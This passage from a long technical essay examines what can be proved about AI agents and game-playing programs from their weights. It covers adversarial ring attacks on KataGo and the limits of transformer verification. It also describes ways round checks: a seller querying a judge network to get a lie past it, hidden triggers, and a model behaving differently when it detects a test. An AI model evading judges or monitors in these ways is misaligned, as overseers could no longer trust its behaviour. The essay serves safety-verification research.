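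It isn't clear that an owner should want the fourth claim to hold. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, and earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to earn the 5 in this case. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because some opponent could cooperate with all programs except that one.

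### What this demands of a readable program

DupocBot cooperates with a program only if it can find a short enough proof that the program will cooperate with it. The program therefore has to be easy to reason about as well as open to inspection. If proofs use 20 different symbols, there are about $10^{130}$ strings of 100 symbols to search. Duclaux and colleagues call this search computationally impractical. They worked out the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them, in about 159,000 lines of Lean written mostly by AI agents.

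Duclaux and colleagues count model weights as programs too, but a feedforward network performs a fixed number of operations, so the code around it would have to carry out any long proof search. The problem is much easier if only one side reads the other's weights. A buyer with the seller's weights can verify the seller's network with the methods described earlier and then choose its own policy. This process isn't circular if the seller responds only to the buyer's moves.

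*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines programs, written by language models, that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. This approach avoids the proof search but loses the guarantee that the program never cooperates with a defector.

The code that a program reads must also determine what its opponent will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change their program's action without changing what the other side observes, program equilibria without randomization produce only the outcomes of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program from outside has the same weakness if the test inputs differ from those in the real game, because the owner can change the program's behavior on the untested inputs.

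### Exploitability and poker

Minimum payoffs are especially informative in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a *value*, the average payoff that a player gets if both play perfectly. The *exploitability* of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v,$$

where $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the average payoff of an opponent who plays $\sigma$ against $\pi$, and $v$ is the game's value for that opponent. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can do better against this policy than against a perfect player.

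In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because the best response, always playing paper, wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and one that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

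Researchers can compute this number exactly for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $3 \times 10^{17}$ states. They fix the policy and work backward through every sequence of cards and bets. At each of the opponent's decisions, they calculate how likely the policy is to hold each hand, given how it has bet, and pick the action with the highest average payoff for the opponent. The opponent can't see the policy's cards, so it has to choose the same action against all of those hands.

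In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a poker program with an exploitability of about one thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. This means that no opponent can win more than that from it on average.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, far too many for the same calculation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained opponents against KataGo, the strongest Go program with public weights. The win rate of any such opponent gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If players alternate colors and there are no draws, two perfect players each win half their games, so an opponent that wins 97 percent shows that exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

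The attacking program played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It planned ahead by running KataGo's network to predict the replies. The attack used KataGo's public weights only to run the network, so anyone who can run a copy as often as they like could do the same.

The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still change the result, and the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

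A newly trained attacker exploits a more serious weakness in KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

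KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such ring positions. This worked against the original attacker but not against retrained ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defenses. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer. The table shows the best results of ring attacks at high search settings. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, and 64 visits per move are enough for the December 2023 KataGo network to play at a superhuman level.

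| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

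The defenses made attacks harder. Against the program from the nine-round experiment, an attacker trained from an early starting point won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. But the defended programs didn't generalize from the rings they had seen to slightly different ones, which human players find no harder to handle. Training an attacker against the December 2023 network also produced an entirely different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

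KataGo has since adopted transformers, as the analysis service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here*. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't apply to its current networks. Switching to a transformer probably doesn't remove the weakness by itself, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer had it too.

The poker calculation rules out high exploitability for Cepheus, even against attacks nobody has found yet. Testing attacks on KataGo can't do this. Even if every attack on a future version failed, its exploitability could still be high, because someone might later find a better attack. The rule against early passing is an intermediate case, since anyone can confirm from the code that KataGo will never again lose in that particular way, but nobody has a similarly short rule for judging every possible ring of stones.

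### Chance, hidden information and coalitions

If a policy randomizes, claims about what it never does usually become claims about probabilities or averages, which need not be much harder to check. For a network that reads the last $m$ rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the backward calculation still works with average payoffs in place of fixed ones. The weights determine the probabilities but not the individual random draws. An opponent that can also predict the draws, for example because it knows the random number generator's seed, can beat even the perfect rock-paper-scissors policy every round.

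Strategic properties are harder to verify in games with hidden information. Suppose an opponent hides a ball under one of two cups. Each case has a winning choice, but the player can't tell the two cases apart and has to make the same choice in both. A verifier therefore can't pick the best action for each state separately.

When the policy is fixed and only the opponent lacks information, the verifier can assume that the opponent sees everything. This can only help the opponent, so any minimum payoff proved for the policy under this assumption also holds in the real game. But that minimum may be far below what the policy would actually guarantee. In poker, for example, the verifier would assume an opponent who sees the policy's cards.

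Coalitions add cases to check, because a guarantee that holds against each opponent separately can fail against two who work together. Suppose a seller auctions goods to two bidders, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. The seller gets a good price as long as either bidder offers close to what the goods are worth, but a poor one if both agree to bid low.

Logicians have developed languages for such claims. In *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), the formula $\langle\langle C \rangle\rangle\, \gamma$ means that the agents in group $C$ have a joint strategy that makes $\gamma$ true whatever everyone else does. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving taxi and its passenger, who can together ensure that they reach the destination. Such a formula states that a good strategy exists, while a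 buyer with the seller's weights wants to know whether one particular strategy is good. Checking existence is generally harder, because it adds a "there is" in front of the "for every". Existence matters to a buyer who wants to know whether any policy could guarantee what the seller promises.

The difficulty depends heavily on what the agents can see and remember:

| Agents in the group | Complexity of checking an ATL claim |
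|---|---|
| See everything | Polynomial time |
| See only part, and decide from the current observation alone | From $\Delta_2^p$-complete to PSPACE-complete, depending on the version of ATL |
| One agent who sees only part but remembers everything | EXPTIME-complete |
| Several such agents with different observations | Undecidable |

The class $\Delta_2^p$ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it got instant answers to questions in NP. *PSPACE* allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory, and *EXPTIME* allows exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem, even if P = NP. The problem in the last row is undecidable because partners who see different things have to coordinate based on what each has seen, and with unlimited memory that coordination can become arbitrarily complicated.

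These results measure difficulty by the number of states in the game, which grows exponentially with the number of agents and variables. Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues (2021), in *STV+Reductions*, report that this growth had limited verification of voting procedures to toy models. Their tool shrinks the model before checking it, for example by leaving out alternative orderings of independent actions that lead to the same result.

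Mikulski and colleagues check each member of a coalition separately against a simplified description of how the others behave, then check that the others behave as described. This can replace one undecidable question with several EXPTIME-complete ones, provided that someone supplies suitable descriptions.

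## Language-model agents and open-ended conduct

Poker and Go come with complete rules. A language model that sells goods by email works without them, and its buyer may want a promise as broad as "this agent will not deceive or betray me". No current method can prove such a promise from the weights. The argument for this conclusion is that a proof would need four things, and that nobody can supply all of them:

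1. A property of the network's inputs and outputs that holds exactly when the agent doesn't deceive or betray the buyer.
2. A bounded set of situations, described in a form that a verifier can calculate with.
3. A model of the environment, including the other agents in it, because a betrayal usually takes more than one step.
4. A method that gives useful bounds on a network of that size.

The proof cannot be completed if even one required item is missing. Better methods or faster computers would supply some of the missing items, but others would still be missing even with an infinitely fast computer. The argument does not rule out every narrower guarantee, because a buyer may be able to supply everything needed to prove it.

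### Facts that never reach the network

Suppose the seller writes, "Another company has offered me 95," because its owner put this offer in the prompt. The reply is accurate if the offer is real, but misleads the buyer if the owner invented it to push up the price. The network receives the same text and gives the same reply in both cases, so no condition on its inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

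No amount of computing power can remove this obstacle, because the relevant facts are not in the weights. The buyer can get around it by checking the network together with a record of the facts, such as a log of offers signed by the companies that made them. Or the buyer can settle for sincerity, which requires only that the agent assert what it believes. A sincere agent can still pass on its owner's lies, as in the example.

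Sincerity is also hard to define. Ordinary accounts of lying refer to what the speaker believes and what it wants the listener to believe, and nobody has a formula that takes a model's weights and a conversation and returns the model's beliefs. Even with such a formula, the seller could mislead the buyer with true statements. Suppose the seller writes that a machine passed its inspection in March and leaves out that it failed another one in June. Whether this deceives the buyer depends on whether the buyer has seen the June report, so the specification would have to cover the listener's beliefs too.

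Betrayal is easier to specify if the parties have written down what they owe each other. A term like "delivers within ten days of payment" is precise. But many people would also call it a betrayal if the seller delivered on time and then sold the buyer's order history to a competitor, even if the contract didn't cover that.

It isn't clear whether a full definition of deception is merely missing or impossible to give in a usable form. A verifier couldn't use a definition that no program can evaluate, even if philosophers agreed on it. For now, the buyer can specify particular kinds of deception to rule out. For example, "The seller never reports a rival offer above the highest one in the log" is precise if the seller reports offers by filling in a number, but it rules out only one kind of lie.

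Without a full property, the buyer also loses its best protection against hidden triggers, which is a proof over the whole region.

### Using a second network as the judge

Since nobody can write the definition down, an obvious idea is to train a second network to recognize deception from labeled examples. Let $f$ be the agent, $x$ the conversation so far, and $J$ the judge's estimate of the probability that a reply is deceptive. The promise becomes

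$$J(x, f(x)) < 0.01 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

A judge network's approval of the agent's output is a well-defined property. Because the judge also has weights, a verifier can attach it to the agent and treat the two as one larger network. The judge supplies the missing specification, but checking the combined network is a very large computational problem.

A proof would show only that the judge never flags a reply. The judge receives the same text whether the rival offer is real or invented, so it must give both the same score. It also makes mistakes, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to how it handles replies selected to get past it. Suppose it misses 1 percent of lies. A seller that can query the judge could draft 100 versions of a lie and send one that passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent.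 Training the seller to pass the judge's check can unintentionally have a similar effect, because the training rewards whatever the judge fails to flag.

The buyer could try to verify the judge as well, but this requires a specification of what the judge should conclude, which is the definition that was missing. Partial checks are possible, such as checking that replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change the judge's verdict, but a judge could pass every such check and still be consistently wrong about half-truths.

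Judges are more trustworthy when the task is narrow. People rarely disagree about whether a message mentions a rival offer, so they can label thousands of messages and measure how often the judge is wrong. The buyer then has a statistical estimate instead of a proof, and the estimate applies only as long as new messages resemble the labeled ones.

### Why input regions fit text poorly

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible texts of 100 tokens is

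$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier limited to querying the model needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are inputs.

A verifier that has the weights can bound a network's outputs over infinitely many inputs at once, as it does for every box around an image, so the number of possible inputs doesn't by itself rule out verification. The set of all 100-token texts is also easy to describe, because each position can hold any token. This is the right kind of region for a promise that should hold whatever the model reads, such as "never reveals the owner's password". A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so its set of possible inputs is finite, and the claim that nobody can supply a bounded set of situations is too strong.

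It is hard to check a promise that applies only to some texts, such as every message in which the buyer makes a valid offer of 80 or more. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and verifiers draw their regions around these numbers. A small box around a photograph contains pictures that look the same to a person, but no such rule holds for text. "We will not ship before you pay" and "We will now ship before you pay" differ by one letter, yet a buyer should respond to them differently. "83 works for us" and "You have a deal at that price" can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

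The usual remedy is to list the permitted changes. The survey *NLP Verification* (2024) describes verifiers for text that put bounds around a word and its listed substitutes. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of the word's synonyms at each position. If ten words have five options each, the combined region contains all 9,765,625 resulting sentences. It also contains points between the embeddings that correspond to no text, and these can produce irrelevant failures. Some of the sentences also have the wrong meaning, because a synonym list may offer "company" for "firm", which suits "our firm" but not "our price is firm".

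Even over a well-chosen region, the property may be false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, predicted a different next token in 21 percent of cases. The share of answers that changed in substance may be lower, since a different token, such as "Sure" instead of "Yes", can begin a sentence with the same meaning. Someone has to specify which differences matter before a verifier can check for them.

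### What transformer verification reached in 2026

Current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a series of blocks. In each block, attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens by multiplying numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from the other. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from the tokens. Both the multiplication and the conversion make it hard to bound the network's outputs.

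Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reduce the multiplication to a ReLU problem. Suppose two numbers $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1. Their product can't exceed either of them, so

$$qk \le \min(q, k) = q - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - k).$$

Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope $\alpha$ that never rises above it gives $qk \le (1-\alpha)q + \alpha k$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The verifier can tune $\alpha$, just as it tunes slopes in an ordinary ReLU network. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,400 tasks with models that classify reviews as positive or negative, allowing the embedding of a single word to vary within a given radius. For models with six layers, the largest radius they could verify was up to 3.6 times the radius an earlier method reached. With one layer there was little difference, because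 looseness in the bounds builds up across layers.

*Softmax* converts scores into weights by dividing $e^{s}$ for each token's score $s$ by the sum of $e^{s}$ over all tokens. Suppose three tokens carry the values 0, 2 and 3, and each $e^{s}$ lies between 1 and 2. Each weight is then between 0.2 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds the weights one at a time concludes that the weighted average of the values is at least $2 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1$. The average can't actually be that low, because the weights sum to 1 and the first would have to be 0.6. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the true minimum always occurs when some number of the tokens with the smallest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. For three tokens, this leaves four combinations to check. Their averages are 5/3, 5/4, 7/5 and 5/3, so the exact minimum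 is 1.25.

This exact step helps a lot on small image classifiers, but the results fall quickly as the task gets harder. The next table combines these results with those from *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which examined language models. BERT-tiny is a small model used there to classify movie reviews. The image percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly to begin with.

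| Network | Permitted change | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| One-block transformer, handwritten 0 or 1 | Every pixel by 0.03 | 77.8% (20.3% with standard bounds) |
| One-block transformer, all ten digits | Every pixel by 0.02 | 12.9% (3.3% with standard bounds) |
| BERT-tiny, 4.4 million weights | Every embedding value by 0.002 | 95% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Every embedding value by 0.0005 | 98% |
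| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Every embedding value by 0.001 | 92% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Every embedding value by 0.002 | 40% |

For each of 50 texts, the method checks that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the most likely of all 50,257 tokens, in about 22 seconds. These results aren't strict proofs, because the method approximates the network by a linear formula, estimates the error from random samples, and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. A guaranteed bound on the error exists, but on a small test network it was at least 75 times larger than the estimate. Reassuringly, attacks never found a counterexample to a certified result.

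The regions are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token. By that measure, the only real text in each region is the original, which the buyer could check by running the model once. The results may help people study the model's internals, but they don't cover a buyer who rephrases an offer.

A reply consists of many tokens, and the model reads each one before producing the next. If every token had a 98 percent chance of certification, independently of the others, the chance of certifying every token in a 100-token reply would be about 13 percent. Certification is harder still for models that sample their replies, because the verifier has to bound probabilities instead of checking which token ranks highest.

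Several models that anyone can download have about a trillion weights, some 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues also tried a larger version of GPT-2, with 355 million weights, but checked only which token one early layer attends to most. Each sample took about 45 minutes, and they certified 41 percent of the samples.

Verifiers can't yet handle larger models all at once, so Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and then showing that everything one block can output lies inside the region on which the next was verified. So far, the outputs don't all lie inside those regions. At one of GPT-2's middle layers, the region Ladner and Althoff used was about five times too small.

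Agarwal and colleagues suggest replacing the transformer with a *weighted automaton*, a much simpler machine with a finite list of states and a weight for each transition. Computer scientists have checked automata for decades. But the construction covers only a one-layer transformer, and it starts from a table with a row for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has about 2.5 billion rows.

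Scale is a practical obstacle, but NP-hardness doesn't rule out a proof about a particular large model. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that current guarantees for large language models don't cover the network's worst-case behavior. Some cover a filter around the model, or its average behavior on a stated distribution of prompts. Others rely on monitors that check each action against explicit rules while the agent runs.

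### Other agents and the outside world

Unlike a poker program, an agent with an email account and a credit card can hire a contractor, publish a review or start another agent, and nobody has a list of all the possible consequences.

Whether a verifier needs a model of the world outside the agent depends on the promise being checked. "The agent never pays out more than 1,000 dollars in total" concerns only the agent's own actions. The verifier can allow the replies the agent receives to be any text at all, so it needs no model of the people and programs that write them. "The agent never leaves the buyer worse off" concerns consequences, so the verifier would need rules that connect messages to deliveries, markets and other people's decisions. A model of how those people usually behave wouldn't be enough, because they might study the agent's weights to exploit it.

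Some questions are undecidable for an agent that runs forever and can keep unlimited notes. The buyer can avoid this problem by asking only about the agent's next 1,000 messages.

### Proving something about the system instead

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) starts from similar requirements but is more optimistic. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where the details are uncertain, it can allow for more outcomes than could really happen.

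This definition applies to a whole system, so the language model inside it can remain unverified. Suppose a small program, a *gate*, stands between the model and the world and converts whatever the model writes into an action. Let $s$ be the gate's record of what has happened so far, $y$ the model's output, and $G(s, y)$ the resulting action. It is then enough to prove that

$$G(s, y) \text{ is acceptable for every } s \text{ and every possible } y.$$

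The weights no longer matter, even if the network has hidden triggers or behaves deceptively, just as they don't matter with the few lines of software that accept every offer of 80 or more.

Suppose the buyer is worried about paying for goods that never arrive. The two sides agree to use an escrow program with five states: empty, holding the money, delivery confirmed, seller paid, and buyer refunded. It responds to four events: a deposit, a signed confirmation from the carrier, a payment request from the seller, and the end of the deadline. That makes 20 combinations of state and event, and anyone can read the rule for each one. If the program pays the seller only from the state "delivery confirmed", and only the carrier's signature leads to that state, the seller can't get the money before the carrier confirms delivery, whatever either agent writes.

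A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total, so the gate has to track what it has already paid out. The gate must also be the only route to the money, which depends on passwords and permissions that the proof doesn't cover.

Gates can check more complex outputs than payments. *AGDecode* (2026) describes a system that checks program code while a language model writes it. After each token, a solver checks whether the unfinished program can still satisfy the safety rules. In one example, if the line asserting that an array exists is removed, the system blocks the bracket that would begin a read from that array. When a check takes too long, the system accepts the token provisionally and goes back if a later check fails. An operator who wants a guarantee therefore has to wait for the complete program to pass before running it.

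In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a way to prove properties of what a network has learned. In his example, an automated method examined a network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program that also adds. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified software, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that never appeared in training. This avoids the problem of scale if the extracted program is short and the operator runs it in place of the network. The method also depends on an agreed definition of a correct sum. A program extracted from a negotiating network might be just as readable, but there would be no agreed definition of honesty to check it against.

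### How far such guarantees reach

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that the real world rarely fits the models that proofs require, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees would be very hard. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what one group of proposals would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

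Even guarantees that allow for some risk depend on the world model being right. Suppose a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the chance of a violation is at most one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall limit on the chance of a violation is about 1 percent, and improving the verifier would hardly change it.

Steve Omohundro and Tegmark argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AI. Omohundro later replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, where he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He conceded that formal methods aren't widely used, but he expected much more powerful adversaries over the next decade and AI systems that are much better at mathematics.

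His prediction about mathematics has held up well. AI agents wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' computer-checked proofs, for example. The effort of writing proofs is therefore a weaker objection to verified gates than it was in 2024. Making proofs easier to write doesn't resolve Hatfield-Dodds's objections, though. He welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, and he expects anyone who builds it instead of generally capable AI to be uncompetitive.

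They also do not answer Dickson when a promise refers to the physical world. "The seller is paid only after the carrier signs" concerns messages and program states, so a proof can cover it completely. "The seller is paid only if the machine has arrived" also depends on whether the carrier is honest and whether the box contains the machine. The buyer could also require an inspector's signature, but would then have to trust the inspector.

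Tegmark would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell drugs without them. Drug regulators rely on trials, so the comparison supports a weaker demand than proof. Trial results carry over to patients partly because a molecule's effects don't depend on whether it is being tested. A language model may be able to detect a test and could behave differently once it is over.

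A gate also protects only what passes through it. The seller can write that the carrier's system is down and ask for a bank transfer instead. A buyer who agrees may lose the money even though the proof about the escrow program is still correct. The two sides can prevent this by exchanging only prices, quantities and dates through a form. The seller then can't invent an outage, but it also can't explain that the blue model is out of stock and a red one would arrive sooner.

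## What weights reveal short of a full proof

A buyer who wants to keep talking freely with the seller may have to do without a full proof. The weights can still support weaker results. Suppose the buyer worries that the seller will back out after agreeing to a sale:

| Kind of result | Example |
|---|---|
| Proved bound on average behavior | The seller backs out of at most 5 percent of a stated range of sales |
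| Estimate without a proof | It backs out of about one sale in ten million |
| Evidence about the mechanism | One part of the network reads the delivery date, and the decision to back out depends on it |

A proved limit of 5 percent on bad cases is useful to a buyer who makes thousands of ordinary purchases. It is much less useful if the seller can influence which sales come up, because the bad cases may all be among the sales the seller would choose.

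### Proving an average

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved statements of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\,[f(t, M(t))] \ge b,$$

where $M$ is the network, $D$ is a distribution of inputs, and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number $b$ is then a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy on $D$.

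Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. A computer can find each network's exact accuracy by trying all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the input.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks solve the task. This kind of reverse engineering is called *mechanistic interpretability*. Each network has a single attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they receive. On the input 10, 40, 42, 5, about 92 percent of the attention goes to 42 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the network outputs 42.

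This structure reduces the number of cases to check. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would if it filled all their places. To show that the network gets 10, 20, 42, 5 right, it is enough to check inputs made of 42, the final 5, and copies of one other number from the list. There are only 87,360 combinations of largest number, last number and one other number, and each needs a few checks.

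Even shorter proofs avoid listing these combinations. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst member of the group every time. They can also replace the network's tables of scores with simple approximations. The results below are averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to powers of two:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
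| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with shared terms bounded separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group the numbers and approximate two tables | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The drop from 70.2 to 34.9 percent happens for the same reason that interval bounds are loose. If a score is the sum of $10y$ and $-10y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is between −1 and 1, bounding the two terms separately gives a minimum of −11, but the true minimum is −1 because the $10y$ cancels. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss by first moving the part of the second term that depends only on $y$ into the first term, which gives the true minimum in this example.

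The proof with 34 million operations uses some understanding of the network, so it takes about four million times less work than trying every input, which requires none. But a proof of 95.31 percent accuracy leaves up to 787,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong. An opponent who chooses the input, or someone planting a trigger, needs the network to be wrong on only one of them.

### Errors that nobody can explain

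The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. Each matrix is the sum of a very simple matrix and a small remainder with no obvious pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, their upper bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove fell to almost nothing.

A proof has to allow for the worst way the remainders could combine. Ten thousand errors of 0.01 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but usually to about 1 if the signs are random. To use the smaller figure, a proof would have to show that the errors in these particular weights mostly cancel. Often the only known way to show this is to carry out the full calculation that the proof was supposed to avoid. In a deep network, the problem recurs at every layer.

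Better interpretability would help if the remainders had a structure that nobody has noticed yet. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks the remainders have no such structure, and that no short explanation exists for why the errors stay small.

Later proofs cover somewhat harder tasks, including modular addition (arithmetic as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2) and related operations learned by transformers, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes. More detailed explanations of these networks gave better bounds, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a way to grade explanations. Researchers have written the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies this as the main obstacle to using them on larger models and proposes deriving them from a *crosscoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into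 features shared across layers.

### Checking one circuit

A *circuit* is a set of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proved properties of a circuit in a network the size of the smallest GPT-2. The circuit determines whether an open quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

Somani altered the network substantially before proving anything:

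1. The network was trained with attention weights and activations that are simpler for a solver than the standard ones.
2. Somani then removed all 25 normalization steps, which divide by a quantity that depends on the input, and trained the network further to make up for the loss.
3. A short program replaced an attention head. It picks which earlier tokens to read from their identities and positions.
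4. Somani retrained only the weights that carry information into and out of the inserted program, and froze all others.

The final circuit has three connections. On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved that it always makes the same choice as a reference program, that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the choice, and that each connection is necessary for 640 of the prompts. The whole check took 67 seconds.

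Running the circuit 1,280 times would have been enough to confirm the choices, as Somani acknowledges. A fourth property does need a proof, because it covers infinitely many cases. The choice stays the same if every internal value just before the final step changes by up to 0.01. That step is linear, so the largest safe change has an exact formula,

$$\rho = \frac{s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{other}}}{\sum_i |u_{\text{chosen},i} - u_{\text{other},i}|},$$

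where $s$ is a closing mark's score and $u$ lists the weights that produce it. The smallest value of $\rho$ on any prompt was 0.015.

These proofs don't extend to other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. They also don't describe the original network. Somani first looked for small circuits in the network as trained, but kept finding ones that were almost right. For a similar task with brackets, one circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right and another got 255. No circuit got all 512 prompts right in the last test until the search included all 144 of the network's attention heads.

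The network also had other ways to close quotations. With two important attention heads switched off, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. When Somani retrained the whole network around the inserted programs, it reached perfect agreement on the task, but removing all the programs at once then made no difference to its choices. A seller could therefore show a buyer a valid proof about one circuit while another part of the network determines the output. Ruling this out requires a proof about the whole network.

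### Estimating rare behavior

An estimate can assume that errors combine in a typical way rather than the worst possible way, though this means it will sometimes be wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wants to use such estimates for behavior too rare to show up in tests. If a seller backs out of one sale in a million, 10,000 random test sales have only a 1 percent chance of revealing it.

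In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a given token would be a model's top prediction on random text. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight simple distributions of text. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs per model and distribution, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

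One approach, *importance sampling*, makes the rare output more common in testing and then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose the seller backs out only when a contract contains two unusual clauses, each of which appears independently in one contract in 1,000. The buyer can test contracts in which each clause appears independently half the time, so a quarter of them make the seller back out. Contracts with both clauses are 250,000 times as common in the test as in reality, so the buyer divides 0.25 by 250,000 and estimates that the seller backs out of one contract in a million.

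Another approach estimates the probability of a rare output without having to find an input that produces it. It records the model's final internal state on many inputs and splits each state into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favors the output. If the parts vary independently, any first part could occur with any second part, so 65,536 recorded states give 4.3 billion combinations to count. But the method only ensures that the parts are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. For example, if $a$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $a$ and $a^2$ are uncorrelated, yet $a = 1$ never occurs with $a^2 = 0$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that remaining dependence between the parts can bias the estimates.

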